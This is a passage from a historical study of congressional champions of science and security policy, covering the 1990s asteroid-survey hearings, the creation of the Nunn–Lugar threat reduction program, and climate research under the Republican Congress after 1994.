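The House space subcommittee held a hearing on the two studies on 24 March 1993. *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, by Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues, gives the date as 23 March, but Morrison and the list in NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* both give the 24th. Brown, who by then chaired the full committee, began by conceding that members new to the subject would be sceptical. He said they could fairly ask why Congress should bother with it, because "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid."

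Brown first argued that Congress had a duty to look periodically at everything that affected citizens' health and welfare, especially where its attention might push the administration to act. This was a shrewd place to start, because even a colleague who thought the danger absurd could accept that Congress should ask an agency what it was doing. Brown then presented the search as a job for all industrialized countries and a way to replace guesswork with years of warning. He made his grandest claim last, predicting that deflecting an asteroid big enough to cause a mass extinction would be "one of the most important accomplishments in all of human history".

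The weak part of the statement was Brown's claim that the question was no longer if a large asteroid would hit the Earth, but when. That is true over a long enough period, but it doesn't help a member decide whether to pay for telescopes this year. The scientists had a better argument. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) later told the House that an American had an estimated 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from an impact, the same as from an airliner crash and higher than from a flood. Even this figure needs some explaining, because it averages a tiny chance of an enormous death toll, and in almost every century deaths would be close to zero.

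Brown had no local interest to appeal to either. Morrison describes Brown's interest in the hazard as personal and notes that Brown had a physics degree and often called himself a scientist. The speech did not change NASA's position. Huntress testified about the small increase in search funding and in effect turned down the two-decade program of new telescopes.

### The comet and the 1994 amendment

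In March 1993, the month of the hearing, Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet in orbit around Jupiter. The Shoemakers later reported that they received no money from NASA that year. In July 1994 the comet's fragments hit Jupiter over about a week, leaving dark spots as large as the Earth that people could see through small backyard telescopes.

The science committee was working on another NASA bill, H.R. 4489, which Brown had sponsored. The catalogue record of its drafting sessions, *H.R. 4489--NASA Authorization Act, fiscal years 1995 and 1996* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 1994), lists meetings on 12, 13 and 20 July, and fragments were still falling on the last of those dates. According to Chapman, Congress asked NASA for a new plan before the impacts were over, so members probably agreed on the asteroid language around 20 July.

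The new text was much more ambitious than the one from 1990. It required NASA, working with the Defense Department and foreign space agencies, to catalogue within ten years the orbits of all comets and asteroids larger than a kilometre that crossed the Earth's orbit. The requirement applied only "to the extent practicable", which gave the agency wide discretion. Morrison later wrote that the committee had challenged NASA to find 90 percent of them, but that figure came from the scientists, who had used it in 1992, and does not appear in the clause.

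The 1994 text never became law. The House debated H.R. 4489 on 8 August and the Senate took up amendments on 5 October, but the 1994 index entry in the Congressional Record's *Space Policy* lists no agreement between the chambers. In July 1995, Walker proposed a new authorization for fiscal year 1996, one of the two years Brown's bill would have covered (*Introduction of H.R. 2043, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act*, 1995). Congress did not complete another NASA authorization until 2000. When the House approved it, Representative Ralph Hall complained in a statement carried by SpaceNews that it had been "too long" since the authorizing committees had set space policy.

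The asteroid clause seems to have failed along with the rest of the bill, and there is little sign that it caused the failure. The objections in the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1994) concerned space station contracts, transfers to Russia and land-mapping satellites.

NASA nevertheless acted on the clause. The committee had separately asked for a plan to carry out the survey, and NASA set up a working group under Shoemaker whose task repeated the clause's terms, including the ten-year period and the one-kilometre threshold. Astronomers had found only about 7 percent of the objects that size. Shoemaker and colleagues proposed a cheaper system than Morrison's group had, because electronic detectors developed with Air Force money had become far more sensitive. Two dedicated telescopes of about two metres and one or two existing smaller ones would find 60 to 70 percent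 of the asteroids and short-period comets in ten years and over 90 percent in fifteen. With enough help from the Air Force and other countries, the survey might reach 90 percent in ten years.

The plan would cost $24 million over five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. At NASA's existing spending of about $1 million a year, searches would find only a quarter of the objects in ten years and would not reach 90 percent until the middle of the 21st century. In August 1995 NASA quietly sent the report to Congress and recommended against starting the survey because money was tight. By then the Republicans controlled the House, Brown had lost the chair and Dawson had gone. No law required the survey, so NASA could refuse, and the committee held no hearing on it.

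### NASA accepts the goal

In May 1997, NASA managers and advisers met at Breckenridge, Colorado, to reconsider the agency's purposes, and made the danger of impacts a high priority. The space science office then added to its strategic plan the goal of finding 90 percent of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years, but little new money followed. Chapman had heard that some officials at NASA and the White House budget office mistakenly believed the existing searches would be enough.

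On 11 March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning a day later. Carl Pilcher, the acting head of NASA's solar system exploration, had already arranged for a panel to meet in Houston on 17 March to review the asteroid searches. Astronomers told the panel that about $4 million a year might be enough to reach the goal, though in 20 years rather than ten.

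The staff of the House space subcommittee then hastily put together a hearing, held on 21 May, between the openings of two Hollywood films about impacts. The chair was Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican. According to *Asteroids*, a memorandum by a member of NASA's legislative affairs office (Cherry 1998), Rohrabacher opened by praising Brown's long effort to make the executive branch deal with asteroids. He then criticized NASA for adopting the goal without paying for it, and pointed out that the agency had found $50 million for Vice President Gore's project, a satellite to send back pictures of the Earth.

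Rohrabacher also suggested that some of the $1.4 billion for Mission to Planet Earth, NASA's Earth observation program, might be better spent on asteroids. Brown and Gore had spent years pressing for climate research. Rohrabacher's other interests included mining asteroids and reviving a military mission to visit one. The search had gained a supporter in the new majority, but he valued it for different reasons.

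Pilcher committed NASA to cataloguing 90 percent of the large objects within a decade and testified that it was on track. He said NASA had doubled the search budget to $3 million a year and would keep it at least that high. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos thought this budget was at least a third too low. Chapman testified that astronomers had found only about 12 percent of the objects and that, at the current rate of discovery, the job would take nearly a century.

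Hall said the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action, so he and Rohrabacher asked every witness for a two-page plan. In his plan, *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998), Chapman called on Congress to require the full survey in an authorization law and to give it its own line in NASA's appropriation, so that it would not draw on existing research grants. In July, NASA announced a new office for near-Earth objects at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

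NASA had put the goal in its own strategic plan before the 1998 hearing, where Pilcher publicly accepted it, but later accounts often treat it as an order from Congress. The briefing for a 2002 House hearing, posted by SpaceRef, traces the goal to a congressional request in 1994, which is accurate if a committee's request counts as a request from Congress. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a short history by the agency, dates a directive from Congress to 1998. Language from that year's hearing went into draft legislation, but no NASA authorization became law that year.

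### Brown, the scientists and the comet

Several of the same scientists reached similar conclusions in 1981 and 1991, but Congress was waiting only for the second report. The first, from Snowmass, stayed in Shoemaker's backlog and was never published, while NASA published the second within about two years of the House's request. Shoemaker was overcommitted again in 1994–95, and the new report was nearly a year late, but Congress did receive it. Other things had changed since 1981, including the number of asteroids astronomers were finding and the publicity over 1989FC. Even so, Brown and Dawson were probably the main reason NASA produced an official plan when it did.

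The members of Congress who championed the asteroid survey had not thought of the idea, and AIAA might have found another member to sponsor it, but there would have been few to choose from. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the House that ten years earlier there had been very little support outside its science committee for dealing with the hazard.

Chapman thought that without the comet the subject might have languished, and NASA's short history also credits the comet with "significant impetus". It helped turn a request for studies into a request for a survey with a deadline. But Brown had got NASA to carry out both original studies before anyone had seen the comet. A year after the impacts, public interest had already waned, and NASA felt able to recommend against the survey.

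Brown was much less successful at securing funding. After his four years as committee chair, NASA was spending about $1 million a year on searches. Chapman put the figure at $1.4–1.8 million by 1998, before the doubling that Pilcher announced. That October, Chapman had still seen no concrete increase. By 2004, according to AIAA, the figure was about $4 million. Most of the growth therefore came after Brown lost the chair, and it followed NASA's own change of plan, the false alarm over 1997 XF11 and pressure from a Republican.

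NASA's budget also leaves out much of the effort. In 1998 the agency paid only a quarter of the cost of Spacewatch, a search program at the University of Arizona, while private donors covered most of the rest. By mid-1998 more than half of the world's discoveries were coming from LINEAR, a telescope program in New Mexico run by Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the Defense Department.

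## The Nunn–Lugar program is created, 1991–1996

The danger Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar took up in 1991 was much more immediate than an asteroid impact or a warmer climate. The Soviet Union was falling apart with about 30,000 nuclear warheads on its territory. It also had enough bomb material for 60,000 more, 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, and tens of thousands of weapons scientists who were struggling to feed their families, according to NTI's *The Nunn-Lugar Vision*, a short history by a group Nunn helped found.

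Russia held most of the warheads, but there were also long-range nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. At independence, these three countries became the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers, by the count in *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, a page from Lugar's office. Smaller tactical weapons, made for the battlefield, were in 14 of the 15 Soviet republics, according to *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (Newman, 2001), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with congressional staff.

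Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. He was at a conference in Budapest in August 1991 when hard-line officials detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and tried to seize power. The coup failed within days, and Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet defence analyst whom Nunn knew, called and urged him to come to Moscow. Nunn told Budjeryn, in the interview *Sen. Sam Nunn* (2017), that he asked Gorbachev whether he had kept full control of the nuclear arsenal during his captivity. For the first time in their meetings, Gorbachev did not answer. Nunn also remembered visiting NATO bases in the mid-1970s, where officers told him privately that the troops guarding American nuclear weapons were demoralized after Vietnam and had problems with drugs and alcohol. He expected the problems to be far worse in the Soviet army because it had lost an empire.

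Some well-informed people were less worried. Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, testified in September that no republic except Russia had shown any interest in having nuclear weapons. This was reassuring about the new governments' intentions but did not rule out theft or sale by unpaid soldiers and scientists.

### The billion-dollar package fails

Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed in August to move $1 billion from the defence budget into humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union. Nunn wanted to help the Soviets dismantle weapons and convert arms factories to civilian work. In early November, the two chairmen combined their ideas and added them to the annual defence authorization bill while a conference committee of both chambers was settling the final text. Few other members could have done this. Adding the plan so late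 meant that neither chamber had debated it, and Newman thinks colleagues were right to complain that nobody had consulted them.

The timing was also bad. The country was in recession, the House had just voted down a foreign aid bill by 262 to 159, and the Democrat Harris Wofford had won an upset victory in Pennsylvania's Senate race by campaigning on problems at home. Alfonse D'Amato, a New York Republican, accused the plan's sponsors of playing Santa Claus to the Soviet Union. David Bonior, a Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to "take care of our own."

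President George H. W. Bush had an election coming and did not want to look more interested in the Soviet Union than in problems at home. According to Aspin, senior officials including the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, helped to draft the package, but Cheney later called it foolish in public. The White House said only that it had "no objection" to the president having the power to spend the money.

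On 13 November Nunn withdrew the package to protect the $291 billion defence bill, which opponents might otherwise have filibustered. Two committee chairs had written the aid into the bill, but they could not get their colleagues to defend it to voters. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* reported that Nunn rarely lost on this scale. He planned to try again early in the new year, though he feared that election politics would defeat the idea.

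### Twelve days in November

Nunn acted before the new year. Several Soviet visitors came to Washington that autumn, including Kokoshin and Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister responsible for building and dismantling warheads. Mikhailov told a group of senators that his country had to destroy 15,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000", and had neither the money nor the facilities to do it. Accounts differ on whether he said this in late October or after Nunn's defeat, but the senators remembered his uncertainty about the number.

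Lugar, an Indiana Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, then offered to help. On 19 November he and Nunn met David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that had funded years of contact between American and Soviet experts. Hamburg brought three specialists: Ash Carter, a physicist at Harvard; William Perry of Stanford, who was studying the Soviet arms industry; and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution.

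Carter presented a new Harvard study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which Carnegie money had supported. It described how Soviet nuclear weapons might pass to governments that could not keep them safe, how someone might steal, sell or use them, and how parts and knowledge might leak abroad. After the meeting, Carter stayed to draft a bill with Nunn's aides Robert Bell and Richard Combs and Lugar's aide Kenneth Myers Jr.

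Two days later Carter repeated the briefing for 16 senators at a breakfast. Carter and Perry later admitted that some of the support they won there had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and that Nunn had sworn Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

The Senate took up the proposal on 25 November. The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) shows that supporters carefully avoided calling it aid. "To me it is not foreign aid, it is self-defense," Nunn said. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee and had voted against most foreign aid for years, made much the same point for his constituents. Jesse Helms, one of the most conservative senators, cosponsored it after Nunn accepted his request that Americans be able to verify the destruction. The Senate approved the amendment by 86 votes to 8.

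Most accounts give the Carter briefing much of the credit. In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review of the foundations' part in the law, Soskis (2013) explains that some accounts treat the failed package as a control, since a similar bill failed before the briefing and passed after it. But this comparison doesn't isolate the briefing's effect, because too much else changed in those twelve days. Lugar had made the effort bipartisan, intelligence officials had given the Senate Intelligence Committee alarming reports, and party leaders had agreed to stop attacking each other over the issue. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, argued that Democrats could not fairly criticize Bush for spending the money if they had voted for it, and Al Gore agreed. Soskis also writes that several senators voted against the first package and later changed their votes, but Nunn had withdrawn it before any vote.

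This political cover probably mattered more than the contents of the proposal. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, said he could support the amendment partly because its sponsors had removed humanitarian aid and retraining for soldiers. Yet within hours the Senate also voted 87 to 7 to spend $200 million airlifting food and medicine to Soviet cities. Together the two measures came to $700 million, not far short of the $1 billion that had been unthinkable two weeks earlier.

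Bush contributed little to the turnaround. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that the White House supported the new version, but during the debate neither Dole nor Ted Stevens, a senior Republican, knew the administration's position. Nunn said he had found neither opposition nor active support from the White House.

The idea predated the briefing. Nunn says he began working on it with his staff on the flight home from Moscow, and Carter and Perry found when they arrived that the senators' staff already had a similar scheme. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed something like it without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as quickly. Aspin gathered support in the House, which agreed by voice vote, and Bush signed the law on 12 December. The Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks later, before Nunn could have begun the new attempt he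 had originally planned.

### How the money moved

The 1991 law provided no new money. Nunn had meant to attach his text to a supplemental appropriation, a bill that adds to the year's spending, but it went onto one of the last bills still moving that year, which carried out a treaty limiting tanks and artillery in Europe. Nunn had withdrawn the first package from the annual defence bill, which Carter, Perry and their Harvard colleague Graham Allison later mistakenly remembered as the bill that included the law.

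The amendment allowed the president to transfer up to $500 million that Congress had already given the Defense Department for fiscal year 1992. The money could come from the operation and maintenance account or from the department's working capital, but not from anything essential to military readiness, such as training. The White House budget office had to confirm that the spending counted as defence under the budget limits of the time, so that the money would not come from domestic programs.

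The transfer also needed the appropriators' consent. An earlier draft would have set aside defence money directly, but Byrd had insisted on leaving the decision to an appropriations act. When he then realized that only one suitable appropriations bill was left that year, he added a sentence urging its negotiators to provide the authority. He told the Senate he did not want it said that "the amendment was adopted" and that nothing then happened for two months.

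The final figure was $400 million. Newman suggests the program had too few supporters on the Appropriations Committee, since only two of the members Nunn and Lugar later thanked, Mack and Pete Domenici of New Mexico, sat on it. That doesn't fit very well with the debate, in which Byrd, who chaired the committee, and Stevens both promised to help find the money. Byrd had said he did not know how the House negotiators would react, and the cut may have come from them.

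Before any country could receive help, the president had to certify to Congress that it was committed to:

- spending a substantial amount of its own money on destroying the weapons;
- giving up military modernization beyond its legitimate defence needs, or meant to replace the destroyed weapons;
- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones;
- helping the United States to verify the destruction;
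- complying with arms control agreements; and
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

At least 15 days before committing any money, the president also had to tell Congress which account it would come from and what it would pay for.

Joe Biden, who managed the treaty bill for the Foreign Relations Committee, thought the conditions were illogical. He argued that the United States should dismantle Soviet weapons if it had the chance, whatever the Soviets were doing about human rights. But the conditions helped win votes, and several senators cited them as a reason for their support.

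### Authorized and spent

The Defense Department was slow to spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* explains that several agencies, and several offices within the Pentagon, first had to agree on a policy. The United States then had to negotiate an umbrella agreement with each country, covering the legal status of American staff and the customs rules for equipment, before it could spend anything there. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed the first of these on 17 June 1992. Congress had authorized $400 million for that fiscal year, but more than eight months of it had passed before the department could spend any of the money in Russia. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan reached their own agreements over the next two years.

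Another drawback of the early transfers was that they took money from work the Pentagon had already planned. Congress later gave the program its own line in the defence budget, and in 1993 the department began to call it Cooperative Threat Reduction. By late 1997 Congress had provided $1.6 billion, according to *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations* (Kozaryn, 1997). The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* put the cost over seven years at under $3 billion, less than the country spent on missile defence research in one year. This figure is presumably higher because it included the work of other departments.

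The program, which Bush's officials had not asked for, moved faster after Bill Clinton became president in 1993, in good part because three of its founders joined his administration. Aspin became defence secretary, Perry succeeded him, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the program. Nunn told Budjeryn that it gained real momentum only when Perry took a personal interest.

### The need for friends on the committees

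Even with backers in the Pentagon, the program needed supporters on both the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. In 1991 Nunn could speak for Armed Services and Lugar for Foreign Relations, which proved more useful than two supporters on the same committee would have been.

The amendment reached the floor because Biden, who managed the treaty bill, welcomed it. He opened the debate by calling it potentially "the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history". A hostile manager could have pressed harder the argument that Soviet aid did not belong in the bill. The conditions on the aid also kept the Foreign Relations Committee involved, because treaty compliance and human rights were its subjects and any doubt about them could delay the money.

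The Armed Services Committee mattered because it wrote the defence authorization bill, in which Congress took up the program again every year. In March 1992 Nunn and Lugar toured Russia and Ukraine with Carter, Perry, Hamburg, two other senators and the three staff members who had drafted the law. Carnegie helped to pay for the trip. The senators then persuaded Congress to let the program pay for converting arms factories, cleaning up military sites and housing officers who had lost their posts. These additions were practical, since a missile officer with nowhere to live was unlikely to help dismantle the base. They also gave opponents more to object to, because housing Russian officers looked much more like foreign aid than destroying missiles did.

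Once the program had its own budget line, others could see exactly how much there was to take. In 1995 the Senate's defence bill contained another $365 million for it. Spring (1995) argued in *The Defense Budget for Defense*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the money should go to the B-2 bomber instead, since defence funds ought to improve America's own forces. Unlike a missile silo in Ukraine, a bomber has contractors and workers in many districts. Only a member who helped write the bill was well placed to stop the money being moved in this way before the bill reached the floor. By then Nunn had lost the committee chair to a Republican, though he was still a member.

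The staff also gave the program some continuity. Myers was still working on these subjects in 2004, as staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which Lugar then chaired.

### Domenici and the extension of 1996

In 1996 experts warned Congress that Russian nuclear and chemical sites might supply terrorists because their security was crumbling and their records were poor. Nunn, who was due to retire at the end of the year, and Lugar responded with a second major amendment. Their new partner was Domenici, a Republican who had cosponsored the first one. His home state had two of the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, whose scientists were already helping Russia secure its nuclear material.

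The three senators attached their proposal to the defence authorization bill (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997*, 1996). Trent Lott, the Republican leader, scheduled a separate vote on it for 27 June (Congressional Record, 26 June 1996). The resulting law helped American cities prepare for an attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Congress also expanded work to secure nuclear material at Russian sites, which was mainly the Energy Department's responsibility.

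This gave the program a new kind of support. Few voters would ever see a guarded warehouse in Siberia, but mayors and fire chiefs in every senator's state would notice training and equipment. The Energy Department's share brought in members who cared about the laboratories, and Domenici's seat on the Appropriations Committee also helped.

Until fiscal year 1997, the Energy and State departments mostly contributed experts to projects in the Pentagon's budget. That year, each took over the funding and management of its own projects, so more committees had a part of the program to protect. An opponent could no longer end the whole effort by deleting one line in the defence bill. But no single committee now oversaw all of it, and supporters had to follow more bills to defend the whole program.

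### The warheads leave

The most visible result was the removal of all nuclear warheads from the three new states, completed in Kazakhstan in 1995 and in Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. The warheads went to Russia, and together they outnumbered the arsenals of Britain, France and China combined. To reduce the risk of theft, the United States also flew 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for dozens of bombs, out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan in a secret 1994 operation called Project Sapphire.

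It is hard to say how much of this the program caused. Russia had quickly recovered the tactical weapons from the other republics, and that work was not part of the program. Newman describes a mutual interest in removing the long-range weapons as well, and all three governments had other reasons to give them up. But the removal was expensive, and the three countries were desperately poor. Nunn thinks the American money played a huge role, "psychologically as well as economically". He is not a neutral judge, but it is hard to see who else would have paid at the time. Destroying the missiles and silos also made the decision harder to reverse, because any later government that wanted a nuclear force would have to build one almost from nothing.

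### The charge that aid freed Russian money

Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican and one of the eight who voted no, raised the main objection during the 1991 debate. He argued that money is fungible. The Soviets had already promised to destroy these weapons, so if the United States paid for it, they could spend the savings on something else, including new weapons. Wallop also asked who would decide whether a country was spending a "substantial" amount of its own money. Lugar could only reply that the president would. Robert Smith of New Hampshire, who also voted no, had put the point more simply a few weeks earlier, saying that if the Soviets needed money, they should stop building missiles and submarines.

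The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, made the same case in 1996 with more recent examples. It argued that the program had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed resources for modernization and the war in Chechnya, and that Congress should end it.

Supporters pointed to the conditions. Paul Sarbanes of Maryland stressed that American money would not replace the recipient's own, because the president first had to certify a substantial contribution. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the law required only that a country be *committed* to the conditions, and Russia could make that commitment in good faith while its generals ordered new missiles.

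Nunn's later explanation is more convincing. Aid frees money only if the recipient would otherwise have paid for the same work, and he doubted that governments struggling to feed their people would have put disarmament first. One of Gorbachev's aides had told American officials that the Soviet military would need 40 years to dismantle its arsenal with the means it had. A program that brought the work forward by decades mostly paid for things Moscow would not have done soon, so it freed little money for other uses. The law also favoured American technology and technicians, and much of the money went to American contractors, so Russia received cranes, containers and services that it could not easily divert to building tanks.

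The objection is stronger for Russia than for the other three countries, because Russia kept a nuclear arsenal and continued to modernize it. Some of the aid must have paid for work the Russian military would have done anyway. But the Cato Institute also complained that the program had achieved very little and had not yet had the chance to waste much money. If that was true, the program could not have freed much Russian money for the war in Chechnya.

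## The 1994 election and climate research without its champions

In November 1994 Republicans won control of both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years. Their share of all seats rose from 41.5 to 52.9 percent, according to *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap 2003). From January 1995 they chaired every committee, including the one George Brown had used to promote asteroid surveys and the one Sam Nunn had used to promote securing Soviet weapons.

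### Lost chairs and a closed office

Nunn lost the chairmanship of the Senate Armed Services Committee to Strom Thurmond of South Carolina. Robert Walker of Pennsylvania, who had urged action on global warming in 1982, became chairman of the House science committee. Brown became its ranking member, and the House Committee on Science's *House Report 104-887* (1997) lists him as still in that post two years later.

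Losing a committee chair weakened Brown more than it weakened Nunn. Senators can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, so a majority usually has to bargain with respected members of the other party. Nunn still managed to extend his program in 1996. In the House, a united majority can pass a bill without any minority votes, and Brown could no longer even call a hearing on NASA's refusal to start the asteroid survey.

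The new House majority also cut committee staff by about a third and limited committee chairs to six years. Democrats lost staff both because the majority hires most of them and because there were now fewer jobs to fill. The harm to any one program is hard to determine, since even Dawson's departure from the science committee may have had other causes.

Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised both chambers on scientific questions since the early 1970s. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. In 1991 the office had published a long study of how the United States could reduce its greenhouse gas emissions. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried and failed to save the office, even though his party controlled Congress. It closed on 29 September 1995 because Congress stopped funding it, although Congress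 never repealed the law that created it. By contrast, many programs continue to receive money after their authorizations expire.

### Gore and Wirth leave the Senate

Climate research had already lost two of its advocates in Congress. Tim Wirth did not run again and left the Senate in January 1993, the same month Al Gore became vice president. Wirth joined the State Department, where he oversaw the American side of the climate negotiations.

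Gore could now do things that no senator can. Weart credits him and others with persuading President Clinton to endorse a Climate Change Action Plan, which formally committed the country to returning its emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, the target governments had agreed on at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. When talks on a stronger treaty nearly collapsed at Kyoto in December 1997, Gore brokered a last-minute compromise. He also saw that a national assessment of the effects of warming, which Congress had required in 1990, could build support outside Washington. More than 300 scientists took part, along with thousands of ranchers, farmers, local officials and other citizens.

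He had much less influence over Congress. The action plan relied on inexpensive measures such as energy efficiency, partly because Clinton did not want to spend political capital on a problem that would not become acute during his term. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 to warn that it would reject any treaty that seriously harmed the economy, or that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries, and Clinton never submitted it for ratification.

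Gore would probably have achieved less by staying in the Senate. He would have been in the minority from January 1995, and one more senator could hardly have reversed a vote of 95 to nothing. As vice president he had influence over the treaty and the assessment, and he gave up little that he would not have lost anyway. But his successors were able to undo most of this work. George W. Bush's administration repudiated the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, suppressed the assessment, and forbade government scientists to use it.

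Gore was both vice president and the best-known advocate of climate research, which also made it easier for opponents to treat climate as one party's cause and gave Republicans more reason to attack the research. Weart traces the alliance between climate scientists and Democrats to the budget fight of 1981, but the subject was still not strongly partisan in 1992. That year the Senate approved the climate treaty signed at Rio without a roll-call vote, according to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*.

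### Rohrabacher's hearings

Dana Rohrabacher, who later supported the asteroid survey, became chair of the House science committee's energy and environment subcommittee in 1995. That February he announced three hearings on whether politics had corrupted the science of ozone depletion, global warming and dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. He had already called the theory of global warming "at worst...liberal clap trap", according to the American Institute of Physics (1995) account of the first hearing.

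That hearing, on 20 September, dealt with ozone and two Republican bills to stop the phase-out of CFCs. Lynn Rivers, a Michigan Democrat, asked John Doolittle, the sponsor of one of the bills, which peer-reviewed publications he had consulted. Doolittle pointed to Fred Singer, a sceptical scientist who was about to testify. When Rivers objected that Singer did not publish in peer-reviewed journals, Doolittle refused to get into "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents."

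None of the seven witnesses at the climate hearing on 16 November argued that the climate would not change, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Rohrabacher Challenges Implications of Global Warming* (1995). They disagreed about how much it would change, how harmful the change would be and what to do about it. Patrick Michaels of the University of Virginia pointed out that estimates of future warming had fallen, and distrusted predictions of ecological disaster. Thomas Moore, an economist at the Hoover Institution, thought warming would be good for humanity. William Nierenberg, who had chaired the National Academy's 1983 panel, was sure that carbon dioxide would affect the climate but thought it safe to wait before acting. Still, he agreed with Vern Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, that society should curb emissions in the short term "even if it costs a little bit."

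Rohrabacher had also invited Gore, who declined. At the end, Rohrabacher said he was "more skeptical now than before the hearing". But the witnesses had all said they supported continued research when he asked them. Jerry Mahlman, a climate scientist at NOAA, warned that the latest federal budget had already reduced the government's ability to collect data. Rohrabacher and Walker introduced bills that year to make large cuts in environmental research, especially on climate and energy, and the House passed the cuts.

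No agency or scientist faced formal action as a result of the hearings. In October 1996 Brown published his staff's report on all three hearings, summarized in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science* (1996). The staff found no credible evidence of misconduct and objected that the majority had treated Congress as a court for deciding scientific truth. Brown no longer chose the subjects or controlled the witness list, so he had to answer the charges afterward, eleven months after the climate hearing.

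### The witnesses before and after 1995

McCright and Dunlap examined the 37 main congressional hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997 and sorted the 287 testimonies by the interests each witness represented. Five leading sceptics, including Michaels and Singer, testified seven times in the last five years of Democratic control and six times in the first three years of Republican control, an increase from 1.4 appearances a year to two. Appearances by fellows of conservative research organizations, some of whom were among the five, rose from three to six.

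Mainstream scientists' role in testimony shrank far more than the sceptics' grew. In 1992, natural scientists who were neither government administrators nor linked to industry or environmental groups gave 34 of 71 testimonies. In 1997 they gave one of 26, while industry representatives and their allies gave 14.

McCright and Dunlap conclude that the Republican takeover created an opportunity for the sceptics. Their figures support this only in part. The mainstream scientists' share of testimony began to fall after 1992, when the Rio summit was over and Democrats still ran both chambers. In 1994, still under the Democrats, the leading sceptics gave a quarter of the natural scientists' testimonies. The two groups were roughly equal after that, but in 1997 this meant one witness each. The number of hearings also fell, from nine in 1992 to an average of three a year between 1994 and 1997. McCright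 and Dunlap suspect that Republican chairs contributed to the decline but concede that they cannot show it.

Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues (2015) found a less dramatic pattern in a much larger sample. *Scientists' views and positions on global warming and climate change* coded 1,350 testimonies from 253 hearings between 1969 and 2007. Of the scientists' testimonies that took a position on whether the world was warming, 86 percent said it was. Under Republican Congresses, 75 percent of scientists' testimonies that took a position said warming was real and caused by people. These percentages exclude the many scientists who gave no opinion, and they don't measure whose testimony members listened to. But they make it unlikely that members doubted the science merely because nobody had explained it to them.

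Rohrabacher credited the Republican takeover and his own chairmanship with "finally" letting members hear both sides, according to OC Weekly, a newspaper in his part of California. Statistical studies often use party control to measure a program's political support, but this can hide large differences between chairs of the same party. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, chaired the House science committee in March 2001. On the day President Bush announced his opposition to controls on carbon dioxide, Boehlert called that position "misguided and unjustified", according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Science Committee Hearing on Global Climate Change* (2001). Within minutes the committee's senior Democrat, Ralph Hall of Texas, praised the president for it. Hall later switched parties and by 2008 was the committee's senior Republican, according to the House Committee on Science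 and Technology's *A History of the Committee on Science and Technology* (2008).

### The Global Change Research Act

While these arguments went on, the government kept paying for climate research under a law passed before the champions left. Reagan administration officials had begun planning a research program across several agencies, and President George H. W. Bush endorsed it in 1989. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, had introduced a bill that January, and Congress passed it in 1990 as the Global Change Research Act. The public alarm of 1988, which Wirth and Hansen had done much to increase, pushed politicians towards visible action. But the agencies did much of the design work, so the program's creation depended less on any one champion than the asteroid survey's had.

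The Act set up the U.S. Global Change Research Program to coordinate the agencies' work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), the program must write a research plan every ten years and update it every three, report to Congress each year, and assess the effects of global change at least every four years. Congress required each assessment to cover agriculture, energy, water, health and other subjects, and to project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years.

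The program has never had a central budget. Congress appropriates money directly to each agency, and the program then adds up what the agencies say they spent on its subjects. By that method its budget passed $1 billion in 1991, reached $1.8 billion in 1995, and was about $2.5 billion in 2015. Weart calculates that the 2015 figure was only slightly higher than the 1995 one after inflation. The Congressional Research Service has converted several years' totals into 2023 dollars:

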